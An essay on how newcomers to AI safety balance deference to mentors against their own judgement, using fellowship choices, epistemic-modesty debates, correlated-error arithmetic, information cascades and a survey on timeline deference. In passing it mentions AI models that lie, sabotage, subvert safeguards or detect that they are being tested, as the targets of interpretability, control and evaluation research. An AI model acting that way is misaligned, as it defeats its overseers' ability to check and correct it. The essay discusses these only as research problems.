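# Deference and independent judgement among newcomers to AI safety

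## What newcomers to AI safety must decide, and whose judgement they can use

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about how soon such harm could come, what would cause it and what would prevent it. Their work is divided into research agendas, each with its own account of the danger, its own methods and its own idea of how results would help. Newcomers usually have to join an agenda long before they can judge the arguments for it, so they rely on mentors, colleagues, friends who entered the field earlier, and funders, who will pay for only some kinds of work.

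Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They argue that the name should cover all harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, but also observe that safety researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophe from future systems. Newcomers will mostly meet this narrower sense.

### A choice within a week

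Suppose a machine learning graduate has won a place on a fellowship, a programme of some weeks or months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. At MATS, a large AI safety fellowship based in Berkeley and London, one group of mentors opens the programme with a session in which dozens of researchers from AI companies and nonprofits pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try projects and submit their preferences, and they start on an assigned project in week two. The graduate has narrowed her choice to two projects, either of which she could do. One mentor wants help reading a language model's internal computations for signs that it is lying. The other wants a monitoring system that would catch sabotage by a model even if nobody understood how it worked internally.

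The lie-detection project belongs to interpretability and the monitoring project to AI control. In plain terms, the main agendas are these:

- Interpretability: explaining a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer those computations in detail.
- Evaluations: testing what a model can do and tends to do, above all whether it has dangerous abilities.
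- AI control: arranging safeguards so that people could get useful work out of a model even if it were trying to subvert them.
- Scalable oversight: finding ways to supervise models that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors.
- Agent foundations: working out in theory how an intelligent agent should reason and make decisions.
- Governance: designing the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that constrain how people build and use AI.

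The full list of options is much longer. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists 27 topics in technical safety, excluding governance. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises some 800 links, partly to help new researchers orient themselves. Its compilers warn that they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the work and spent only about two hours on each entry. If the graduate spent two hours on each of the 27 topics, she would need 54 hours, more than her whole trial week, and would still know each topic only superficially.

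To choose on the merits, she would also need a view of when powerful AI will arrive. A monitoring system that works on today's models looks attractive if powerful AI is two years away, but fifteen years would leave time for slow work on how networks compute. Company leaders disagree about the timing. Arb Research collected public statements by the leaders of five large developers as of late 2025. Their dates for fully automated AI research, or in one case for superintelligence, ranged from mid-2027 to as late as 2035, and one company's leaders had given no date. Their stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe ranged from about zero to 25 percent.

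She would also need a view of how AI could cause harm. Control researchers plan for a worst case in which the model is misaligned (it pursues aims its developers did not intend) and works against its safeguards. If she thinks a more likely danger is that criminals will use an obedient model to build a weapon, neither project is an obvious fit for her.

She would also have to ask whether the research would help even if it succeeded. A lie detector protects people only if companies install it and act on its alarms. Ordinary failures provide some evidence of this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers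 to use them. Anyone persuaded by that has a reason to prefer governance to both projects on offer.

Employers would like researchers to have thought about these questions. When MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, one recommendation was that researchers should learn which threats are plausible, which agendas address them and what each approach assumes. The graduate largely does not know these things in her first week.

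### Why the field gives weak feedback

Newcomers to AI safety cannot yet judge a research agenda by its track record, because nobody can yet observe whether it prevents the catastrophe it targets. In many applied fields they could, for example by checking whether a treatment cures patients.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. A steady monthly hazard of 0.01 adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a yearly risk of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The natural measure of a safety agenda's worth would be how much it lowers the hazard, but nobody has measured this.

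If an agenda halved the hazard to 0.005 a month, the yearly risk would fall to about 6 percent, a large gain. Yet an observer would learn almost nothing from a year without disaster about whether the agenda worked. A quiet year has a probability of 0.94 if the agenda works and 0.89 if it does not, so someone who started at even odds would end the year about 51.5 percent confident that it worked. The observer would learn more from a catastrophe, but too late to use the information.

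Researchers therefore measure stand-ins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which is about handing alignment research over to AI systems, names several: honesty tests, probes of a model's internals, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Each gives a real result, but someone then has to judge what it implies about the systems that matter. Sandwiching, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, is a well-known example from scalable oversight. A supervisor uses some technique to oversee a model that knows more than she does about a subject, and an expert who knows more than the model grades how well the supervision went. Researchers hope that techniques with good grades will also work in domains where no expert exists, but without an expert, nobody can grade whether they do.

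Testing is also difficult because a model may detect that it is being tested. *AI safety seems hard to measure*, an older essay on the blog Cold Takes, uses the cyclist Lance Armstrong to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether an intelligent agent is behaving well or only appearing to. Casper and Mindermann list evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is under evaluation, among the tendencies that are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The graduate also cannot rely on an outside body to check claims for her. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports, from a structured review of the literature, that alignment research has almost no institutionalised independent verification.

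Feedback is better in some areas than in others. For harms that already occur, people can count incidents and see whether a safeguard reduces them. Casper and Mindermann call the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images comparatively mature, with adoption as the main obstacle. Researchers in any agenda also get quick feedback on their craft. The graduate will know within days whether her lie detector works on her own test cases. But a mentor with twenty good papers has mostly shown that he is good at the research. The papers are much weaker evidence that the research will prevent a catastrophe, which is the question on which she most needs his judgement.

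### Deference and the beliefs it produces

Suppose a newcomer, after a few evenings of reading, thinks there is a 30 percent chance that interpretability will be able to catch a deceptive model in time. Her mentor and most of the people who sit near her put the chance at 70 percent, and she settles on 55.

The 30 percent is her independent impression, which is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence if she set aside what others think. The 55 percent is her all-things-considered belief, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. She moved from 30 to 55 percent through deference, which means holding a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted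 term for each person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. EA Forum also records that Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

Her independent impression can include what she has learned from other people's evidence and arguments. If the mentor shows her an experiment and she understands it and finds it convincing, her own estimate might rise from 30 to 45 percent, and none of that rise is deference. She leaves out only the fact that he believes the claim. In practice the two are hard to separate, since she will follow some steps of his argument and take others on trust. It still matters which figure she passes on, because if she tells a friend "55 percent" without explaining that it includes deference to the mentor, and the friend then asks the mentor too, the friend will count his view twice.

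People in the field also often talk about inside views, by which they mean beliefs that a person can derive and defend from their own model of the problem. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a judgement based on the details of a case rather than the base rate of similar cases.) The graduate's 30 percent is hardly an inside view yet. It would become one when she could explain what a deceptive model's internals would have to look like for the method to fail, and defend that explanation against a critic. Newcomers often hear that they should form their own inside views, which is a lot to ask. Doctoral students take years to gain that sort of command of one narrow subject, and in AI safety the best-informed people contradict each other.

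She might think interpretability is more promising but still join the control project, because she is better at building monitoring systems or because its mentor has a free place. The number of people working on an agenda is therefore a poor measure of how many believe in it.

### The way in, and how many take it

Whose opinions a newcomer hears depends a good deal on how she entered the field. The usual path runs from a course or reading group to a fellowship, and then to a job or research grant. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory updated in November 2026, calls mentored research programmes the most common route into a research role for people from outside the field. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, gives engineers four to five weeks of technical training before they join such a programme. Fellowships last ten weeks at ERA in Cambridge, thirteen weeks at LASR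 Labs in London and five months at Astra in Berkeley. Most programmes recruit once or twice a year and keep applications open only briefly, so a candidate's options may depend on the month she starts looking.

An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, according to a projection made that April. The field had about 1,100 full-time workers according to a September 2025 count, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400. By these figures, about twice as many people would finish fellowships in 2026 as were working full-time in the field in September 2025.

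That ratio is surely too high. The count covered only organisations known for safety work, and it included ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a researcher there estimated eighteen. Some fellows complete more than one programme, and some leave the field. Conference papers also suggest that the count missed many people. In 2026, ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 999 papers that a language model classified as AI safety. Of the 954 whose full text was available, about 150 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Many people who publish on safety evidently never went through the fellowships, and fellowship mentors may have little influence on what they think.

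For those who do take the usual path, experienced supervisors are scarce. In interviews, MATS Research found that organisations short of senior staff must avoid hiring mistakes. They give most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Social proximity, which is closeness through mentorship, shared offices, friendship, co-authorship or a common funder, therefore strongly affects who gets a job. It also means that the graduate needs a reference from the person best placed to tell her whether the agenda is worth pursuing. This gives fellows an incentive to bend their opinions to suit their mentors, though the interviews do not show that they do so.

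### Selection and influence

By the end of the summer the graduate and her mentor agree that interpretability is the field's best bet. Working with him may have changed her mind, which is influence, or she may have sought him out because she already thought so, which is selection. MATS applicants choose among streams, each of which consists of a mentor or group of mentors and the fellows who work on their agenda. Because applicants choose by research interest, some selection is bound to occur before they meet their mentors. Selection can continue afterwards if fellows who lose faith in an agenda leave and a later survey reaches only those who stayed. The graduate and her mentor may also agree for a separate reason, such as having both read the same persuasive paper.

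Fellows' agreement with their mentor looks the same whatever caused it. Suppose that nine of the ten fellows in a stream rank its agenda first in September. If nine already did so when they applied, the mentor need not have changed anybody's mind. If only four did, five have changed their minds, but they may have done so because of a new result that the whole field was discussing. Separating these explanations would require knowing how opinion shifted over the same months among similar applicants who went to other mentors or narrowly missed a place. Even the application form is a doubtful baseline, because applicants have reason to sound keen. Assigning fellows to mentors at random would give a much clearer answer, but some fellows would get mentors they did not ask for.

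As evidence, the nine fellows' opinion counts as something like nine judgements if they reached it separately, before they met the mentor, or fewer if they had all been reading the same blog posts. If they took it from the mentor on trust, it counts only as his judgement. A funder or next year's applicant will usually see that nine people agree, but not how they reached their opinion.

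## When relying on other people's judgement makes beliefs more accurate

The simplest argument for deference is that other people have thought about the question for longer. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial, so if the two disagree she should take the clock's reading.

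Lewis also argues for deference between equals. Suppose Adam and Beatrice know the same facts, reason equally well and have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and would do best, over many such disputes, to answer 0.6. Adam should answer 0.6 too, since an opinion is not more likely to be right just because it is his. If he gave his own view extra weight because the shape of the leaves impressed him, he would count the leaves twice, because he had already considered them when he arrived at 0.8.

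Averaging people's probabilities can also discard information. Lewis gives an example from Hal Finney in which two coins land out of sight. One person learns that the first coin is heads, another learns that the second is heads, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are. The average is 1/2, yet anyone who hears both reports can work out that both coins are heads, because a person who had learned of a tail would have reported zero. Averaging suits people who have weighed the same evidence differently, but those who hold different evidence do better to pool it. This is a reason for newcomers to ask researchers for their arguments as well as their probabilities.

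### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Averaging reduces error because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Imagine n advisers whose estimates are right on average, each with an error of variance s² (the average squared size of the miss). Let r be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The sum of the n errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

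s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With r = 0 this is s²/n, the case Lewis has in mind. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about three times smaller with ten people than with one, and ten times smaller with a hundred. For any other r, the number of independent advisers who would do equally well is:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty advisers with r = 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of advisers is worth more than 2. Even at r = 0.1, twenty advisers are worth only about 7, and the limit is 10.

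Researchers who have read the same essays and trained under the same few supervisors probably have correlated errors, but nobody knows how large the correlation, r, is in AI safety. Measuring it would require comparing their opinions with the correct answers, which nobody has yet. Agreement alone doesn't show that r is high, because the researchers would also agree if they were all correct.

If r is high, a newcomer should value outsiders more. David Manheim made this point in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), adding that it holds even if the outsiders are slightly less accurate. Suppose one person joins the twenty advisers with r = 0.5, and this person's errors are unrelated to theirs but typically 40 percent larger. With sensible weights, adding that person cuts the variance of the combined estimate by about a fifth, while adding another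 adviser like the first twenty would cut it by about 0.2 percent.

The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If a whole community errs in the same direction, its average will too, however many people are in it. Shlegeris wrote that people in effective altruism generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the opposite is true on any question the community gets systematically wrong, and that its members will not notice because they share the mistake.

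### How a novice can recognise an expert

To defer to an expert, one has to know who the expert is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Many of an expert's premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot check them from her own knowledge. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might still use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

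A novice who cannot judge the arguments directly can still learn from how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, Goldman takes this as a fallible sign that the first knows more. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth answers, which may come from coaching. Smooth answers can mislead a graduate choosing between interpretability and AI control, because a mentor who has defended an agenda for years has met the usual objections and will answer them easily whether or not the agenda is sound.

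As the formula shows, the number of people who hold a belief is weaker evidence for it when their errors are correlated. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their errors have a correlation of 1 with his, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because certifying authorities approve people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that those authorities consider fundamental. For example, a place on an interpretability stream shows that an interpretability researcher thought well of the applicant, which is weak evidence about interpretability itself.

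Mentors have an interest in able people joining their agendas, but since this is true of every mentor, it hardly helps a newcomer choose among them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman and questions whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts conflict.

### Track records when the outcome is decades away

An expert's past accuracy would be the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, if the novice could observe it. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests asking of any expert, "would they know if they were wrong?" He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. He would trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics but not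 about how best to teach it, since the professor has probably not experimented enough to know.

AI safety researchers cannot yet find out whether their agendas prevent catastrophe, although they do learn whether their experiments work. Checking their judgement on the larger question therefore means looking at older forecasts about related things. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) examined the older forecasts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the worry that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that this was almost certain to happen. Garfinkel accepted that newcomers reasonably defer to people who have studied the subject, but argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long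 time.

His evidence was a list of bold predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and using little computing power to write an AI that rapidly improves itself. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

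Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked", which matters because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made fifty predictions at 90 percent confidence would get about five wrong, enough to fill such a list. After the discussion, he conceded in writing that he had not adequately supported his central claim, because he had done little to weigh the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience. He still thought the failures showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident forecasts.

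In the main reply, Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought most people with cleaner records had them because they never made any big claims. He would correct for the overconfidence and still give Yudkowsky's general picture of the problem more weight than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously may have done so because they were too confident.

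They disagreed partly about what an expert's opinion is for. Ngo thought that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that it matters little for this whether the expert's confidence should have been 90 percent or 45. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people who make decisions now need the numbers. His example was work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity, which can save humanity only if AI does not kill everyone anyway. A 50 percent chance of an AI catastrophe halves the value of the work for that purpose, while a 99.99 percent chance divides it by 10,000.

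By the end of the exchange, Ngo proposed judging experts by how well their past recommendations would have turned out. Shah agreed that this would be the better signal but thought it would be extremely hard to obtain, whereas people state many beliefs that others can check. A newcomer deciding between AI safety and biosecurity needs a probability, and Garfinkel's caution applies directly to her. A graduate choosing between interpretability and control would find Yudkowsky's probability of doom much less useful than his reasons for thinking a method will fail.

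### When the expert's reasons stop holding

Even when a newcomer chooses an expert well, she adopts his conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose the graduate believes that interpretability will catch deceptive models because her mentor believes it. He believes it partly because he thinks a lying model must store the truth somewhere in its internal computations, in a form that researchers can find. If a new experiment undermines that assumption, he may change his mind within a week, but the graduate could read about the same experiment without realising that it bears on her belief. She would have to wait for him to change his mind, and if he is too attached to his agenda to do so, she would have no way of noticing that he should have.

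Shlegeris had a similar experience. The argument that first convinced him to take AI safety seriously was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later realised that this argument assumed several things, including that no other technology would transform the world first and that people could do useful safety work before knowing what kind of AI they would face. He thinks there are good answers to these objections, but he believes his mistake was failing to realise that he had only a sketch of an argument.

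He therefore proposes keeping a map of the steps one takes on trust. The idea comes from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user who has not yet proved some step can type "sorry", and Lean will treat the step as proved and check the rest. The graduate's map might have three entries: deceptive models store the truth in readable form, methods that work on small models will work on large ones, and companies will act on an alarm. She could mark the first two "my mentor thinks so" and the third "I have never thought about it". Writing this down need not change her confidence, but she now knows which findings should change it.

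Some readers thought Shlegeris asked too much in wanting researchers to trace a path from their work to a good outcome. Jeff Kaufman replied that a lot of academic research, including much of mathematics, consists of playing with poorly understood ideas, and that AI safety might need such work too. Max Daniel pointed to the ancient problem of squaring the circle, which mathematicians settled some 2,000 years later with tools that nobody working with ruler and compass would have had reason to develop. Shlegeris answered that researchers do need an account of how their work helps, but it only has to persuade them. The exchange consists of personal impressions and historical examples, so it does not settle which way of choosing problems works better, but the case for using the map to guard against stale beliefs does not depend on the answer.

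### Whether an inside view makes a newcomer's beliefs truer

Nanda lists four reasons to form an inside view: truer beliefs, a healthier community, motivation and better research. He is "pretty unconvinced" that it leads to truer beliefs, because he can easily find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their opinions.

Nanda (2022) makes the point more sharply in a later post, *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*. He calls truer beliefs "the obvious reason" to form inside views, but argues that such views feel true far more often than they are. Many people hold inside views that contradict each other, and all of them find their own compelling. He predicts that a person would be right more often than the vast majority of inside views by taking a majority vote of five respected alignment researchers, or even by picking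 one of the five at random and adopting all of that researcher's beliefs. Nobody has tested this, and a test would have the same problem as Garfinkel's list, which is that too few outcomes are known.

Shah quoted the phrase about the obvious reason and replied "No?". He thinks the reason to form inside views is that they lead to better research, and he explicitly took no stance on whether they are more accurate. In his example Bob, a newcomer, asks Alice, an expert, what to work on, and she says "robustness". Her answer leaves out the detailed picture of the problem behind it. If Bob starts a robustness project without that picture, he has perhaps a 1 percent chance of making valuable progress, whereas he might have a 50 percent chance on a different topic he has thought through himself. Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters more, but her topic would have to be more than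 50 times as valuable for Bob to do better by following her advice.

Shah added an exception that covers most fellows. If Alice mentors him, Bob can carry out her agenda, which would probably do more good than either of his other options, because she supplies the understanding he lacks. Nanda likewise describes a mentor's job as lending students a way of thinking until they have absorbed it. Deferring to others about what to work on therefore does much less harm inside a fellowship than it does for someone working alone.

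A person can also separate what she believes from what she works on. Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. The most accurate policy is to give each view 10 percent credence. But a newcomer will get much more done if she picks one researcher at random and commits fully to that person's agenda, even though it is probably the wrong one.

Philosophical arguments about modesty help settle how much a newcomer should trust her own judgement. Lewis holds that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, though a commenter on Lewis's essay warned that his target is not only Lewis's strong version. Yudkowsky objects that people have evidence about their own reasoning and should use all of it. For example, many dreamers believe that they are awake. If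 that obliged everyone to ignore the details of their own experience, a person who was wide awake would have to accept a one in three chance of being asleep.

The objection is good, but it helps only people with some evidence that they reason better than those they disagree with. Lewis would ask them, "How are you better?" An experienced researcher may have an answer. A newcomer in her first month usually has none, so on most questions Yudkowsky's argument gives her little reason to trust her own judgement over that of people who have studied them for years. Yudkowsky also defers to some people. He became reluctant to disagree with his colleague Anna Salamon after a dispute in which she heard and understood his reasons, still disagreed, and turned out to be right.

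A newcomer who decides to defer still has to work out which experts to follow. Lewis discusses a person in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A newcomer who wants to know how dangerous AI is could likewise ask AI safety researchers, machine learning researchers in general or professional forecasters. Garfinkel suggests that averaging the views of people who have thought about AI risk for a reasonable time would be better than following Yudkowsky. But he warns that this group may overestimate the danger, because people who find the arguments unconvincing have little reason to keep thinking about them. Lewis defends epistemic modesty, but he complained that effective altruists and members of the overlapping rationalist community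 deferred too much to a few of their own thought leaders and too little to outside experts.

### One person's accuracy and the group's evidence

Deference that makes one person more accurate can make the group less accurate. In a comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader described simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person announces a weighted average of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more people defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the cow's true weight.

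Suppose each person's own observation of a weight is typically off by 100 kilograms. If a hundred people announce what they observe, their average is typically off by 10 kilograms. If everyone after the first instead announces a mix of 80 percent the average of earlier estimates and 20 percent their own observation, the group's average is typically off by about 44 kilograms, and the first person's observation makes up 43 percent of it. That average is only about as accurate as the average of five independent observations. Yet the next person still gains by following the same rule, because their estimate is typically off by about 40 kilograms, compared with 100 if they relied on their own observation alone. In the extreme case, an information cascade, people's own evidence stops reaching the group.

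Lewis acknowledges the problem, writing that modesty "could be parasitic on a community level". If everyone deferred, nobody would look for new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. He proposes that people report their independent impressions but act on their all-things-considered beliefs. In the cow example, everyone would announce their raw observation before adopting the average, so each person could be both accurate and useful to the group.

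Forming an independent impression takes a glance for a cow but months for a research agenda such as interpretability, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Nanda thinks the community's need for independent opinions is a legitimate reason to form one, but would not spend more than 5 percent of his effort on it. Holding two beliefs at once is also a strain. Lewis proposes that some people spend years investigating an idea they think is probably wrong, but concedes that most may find this psychologically impossible. Nanda says believing in his work matters a great deal to his motivation.

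People who report independent impressions may also damage their reputations. Ngo pointed out that a critic who scores public predictions, as Garfinkel did, will favour those who say little and those who have already adjusted their statements towards everyone else's. A researcher who states her own reading of the evidence, without adjusting it towards other people's views, will be wrong more often, and newcomers who choose whom to trust by counting such errors will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. David Moss, replying to Shlegeris, had the impression that agreement with senior figures in effective altruism was close to essential for getting jobs and grants there. He had no data for this, but if he is right, a newcomer who disagrees with her mentor has a good reason to keep quiet, and the group then loses her evidence even if she has formed her own opinion.

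## How a few forecasts of AI progress spread through the community

A newcomer who asks ten people in AI safety when transformative AI will arrive may hear much the same answer from all ten. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Few people have time to forecast AI progress for themselves, so the ten may have copied whoever spoke first or taken their figures from the same forecast. Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, known in the field as AI timelines, affect which agendas look worthwhile, so it matters how many of the ten answers were reached independently.

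### Copying the first few answers

People can start copying each other even when nobody cares about fitting in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another, each seeing earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. For example, fellows at a dinner might say in turn whether they expect transformative AI before 2035. Yes and no are equally likely at the outset, and each fellow has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. If that evidence and the earlier answers leave yes and no equally likely, the fellow tosses a coin.

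Ana speaks first, so she follows her evidence and says yes. Ben can tell that her evidence pointed to yes. If his does too, he says yes. If it points to no, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says yes. Chloe's evidence points to no, but she knows that Ana's pointed to yes and that Ben's probably did. Yes is still more likely to be right, at 57 percent, so she says yes. Dev hears three yeses, but Chloe would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was. The dinner has become an information cascade, in which Dev and everyone after him say yes regardless of their own evidence.

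The first two speakers both give the right answer with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595, and both give the wrong one with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. In the other 21 percent of cases they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two speakers start again with the same odds. The group therefore ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. If 20 people voted on their own evidence, with a coin toss to settle ties, the majority would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. Three people voting this way would be wrong 22 percent of the time, which is still less often than a cascade of any length.

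Yet each fellow acts sensibly. Someone late in the queue is right about 75 percent of the time if she follows the others, compared with 70 percent if she relies on her own evidence. The group is worse off, as it was when people guessed the cow's weight.

Cascades are also fragile. If somebody published one finding that pointed to no and was as reliable as a single fellow's evidence, the next fellow whose own evidence pointed to no would put only 36 percent on yes and would answer no. This would be true after 200 yeses as well as after two, because the followers' answers added no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why fashions can collapse without any obvious cause. A sudden change of mind about AI timelines could have the same explanation, so it need not mean that the new evidence was strong. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani,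 Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), reports the same problems in theoretical models of cascades, namely inaccurate decisions and mass behaviour that is easily upset.

The model depends on people revealing little of what they know. If Chloe had announced "57 percent" instead of "yes", Dev could have worked out that her evidence pointed to no, since otherwise she would have said 88 percent. AI safety researchers often do state probabilities, and some publish long arguments for them. The model therefore fits the choice of an agenda better than timelines, because a fellow either joins a stream or doesn't, and next year's applicants see only which streams were popular. But Dev could have interpreted Chloe's 57 percent only because he knew exactly whom she had listened to, and newcomers seldom know that about the people they ask.

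### Counting one report three times

In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear. This can mislead people, as in a hypothetical network of five where a well-known report gives a 60 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. Three friends have independent impressions of 20, 30 and 40 percent, but each gives the report 80 percent of the weight and their own impression the rest, so they arrive at 52, 54 and 56 percent. A graduate who has not read the report starts at 30 percent. She asks all three friends, weights all four opinions equally, and arrives at 48 percent.

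The report has 60 percent of the weight in her estimate (three friends × 0.25 × 0.8), her own impression has 25 percent and each friend's own impression has 5 percent, though she thinks she has weighted four opinions equally. If the friends had told her their independent impressions, she would have stayed at 30 percent. If she had then read the report and counted it as a fifth opinion, she would have reached 36 percent.

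Talking again makes it worse. Suppose a month later the friends reread the report and average in the same way, which takes them to about 59 percent. The graduate asks them again and moves to 56 percent. Nobody has learned anything new, but she has seen her friends become surer and has become surer herself.

Averaging can't take her past the report's 60 percent, but treating her friends' agreement as separate evidence could. The usual rule for independent evidence is to multiply the odds. If she starts from even odds and three friends simply repeat the report's 60 percent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, she gets 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. That is 77 percent, which nobody in the network believes and no evidence supports.

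Adding more friends would not help, because if a thousand people each gave the report 80 percent of the weight, their average would still be 80 percent report. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, cite a general condition from earlier theory: a crowd stays wise only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. A report that everyone reads fails this condition. The harm depends on the report's quality, and a newcomer could reasonably want a careful report to dominate her belief, but she would be wrong to think that three other people had checked it.

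### Whom people said they followed in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke complained that people readily gave their timelines but seldom said how they had reached them. He suspected that only a small fraction had formed independent impressions, but that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent. He thought that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". He expected this to make people overconfident and to lead groups of friends to converge on similar dates for no good reason.

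The post advertised a survey to find out. The survey asked people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. It was answered by 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular in the field. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) gives the results. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning their own inside view or independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone ranked below the four. Giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

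Some of these answers overlap. Cotra's long 2020 report, nicknamed Bio Anchors, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was 2050. Some respondents named Cotra and some named Bio Anchors, so the raw count treated her and her report as separate sources. Clarke therefore also grouped answers that rested on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors in what he called the Open Philanthropy cluster. A respondent who named all three people may have been drawing on largely the same arguments. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, formed another cluster, and Kokotajlo was in one of his own.

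The survey cannot show how much of the community's opinion came from this cluster. Anyone could answer, and people who respond to a post about deference have probably thought about it more than most. The rankings also don't show how much respondents deferred to each person, since someone might defer to their second choice nearly as much as their first or hardly at all. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names were themselves deferring to people in the main clusters, in which case the results understate how concentrated opinion was. But he also found more variety than he had expected.

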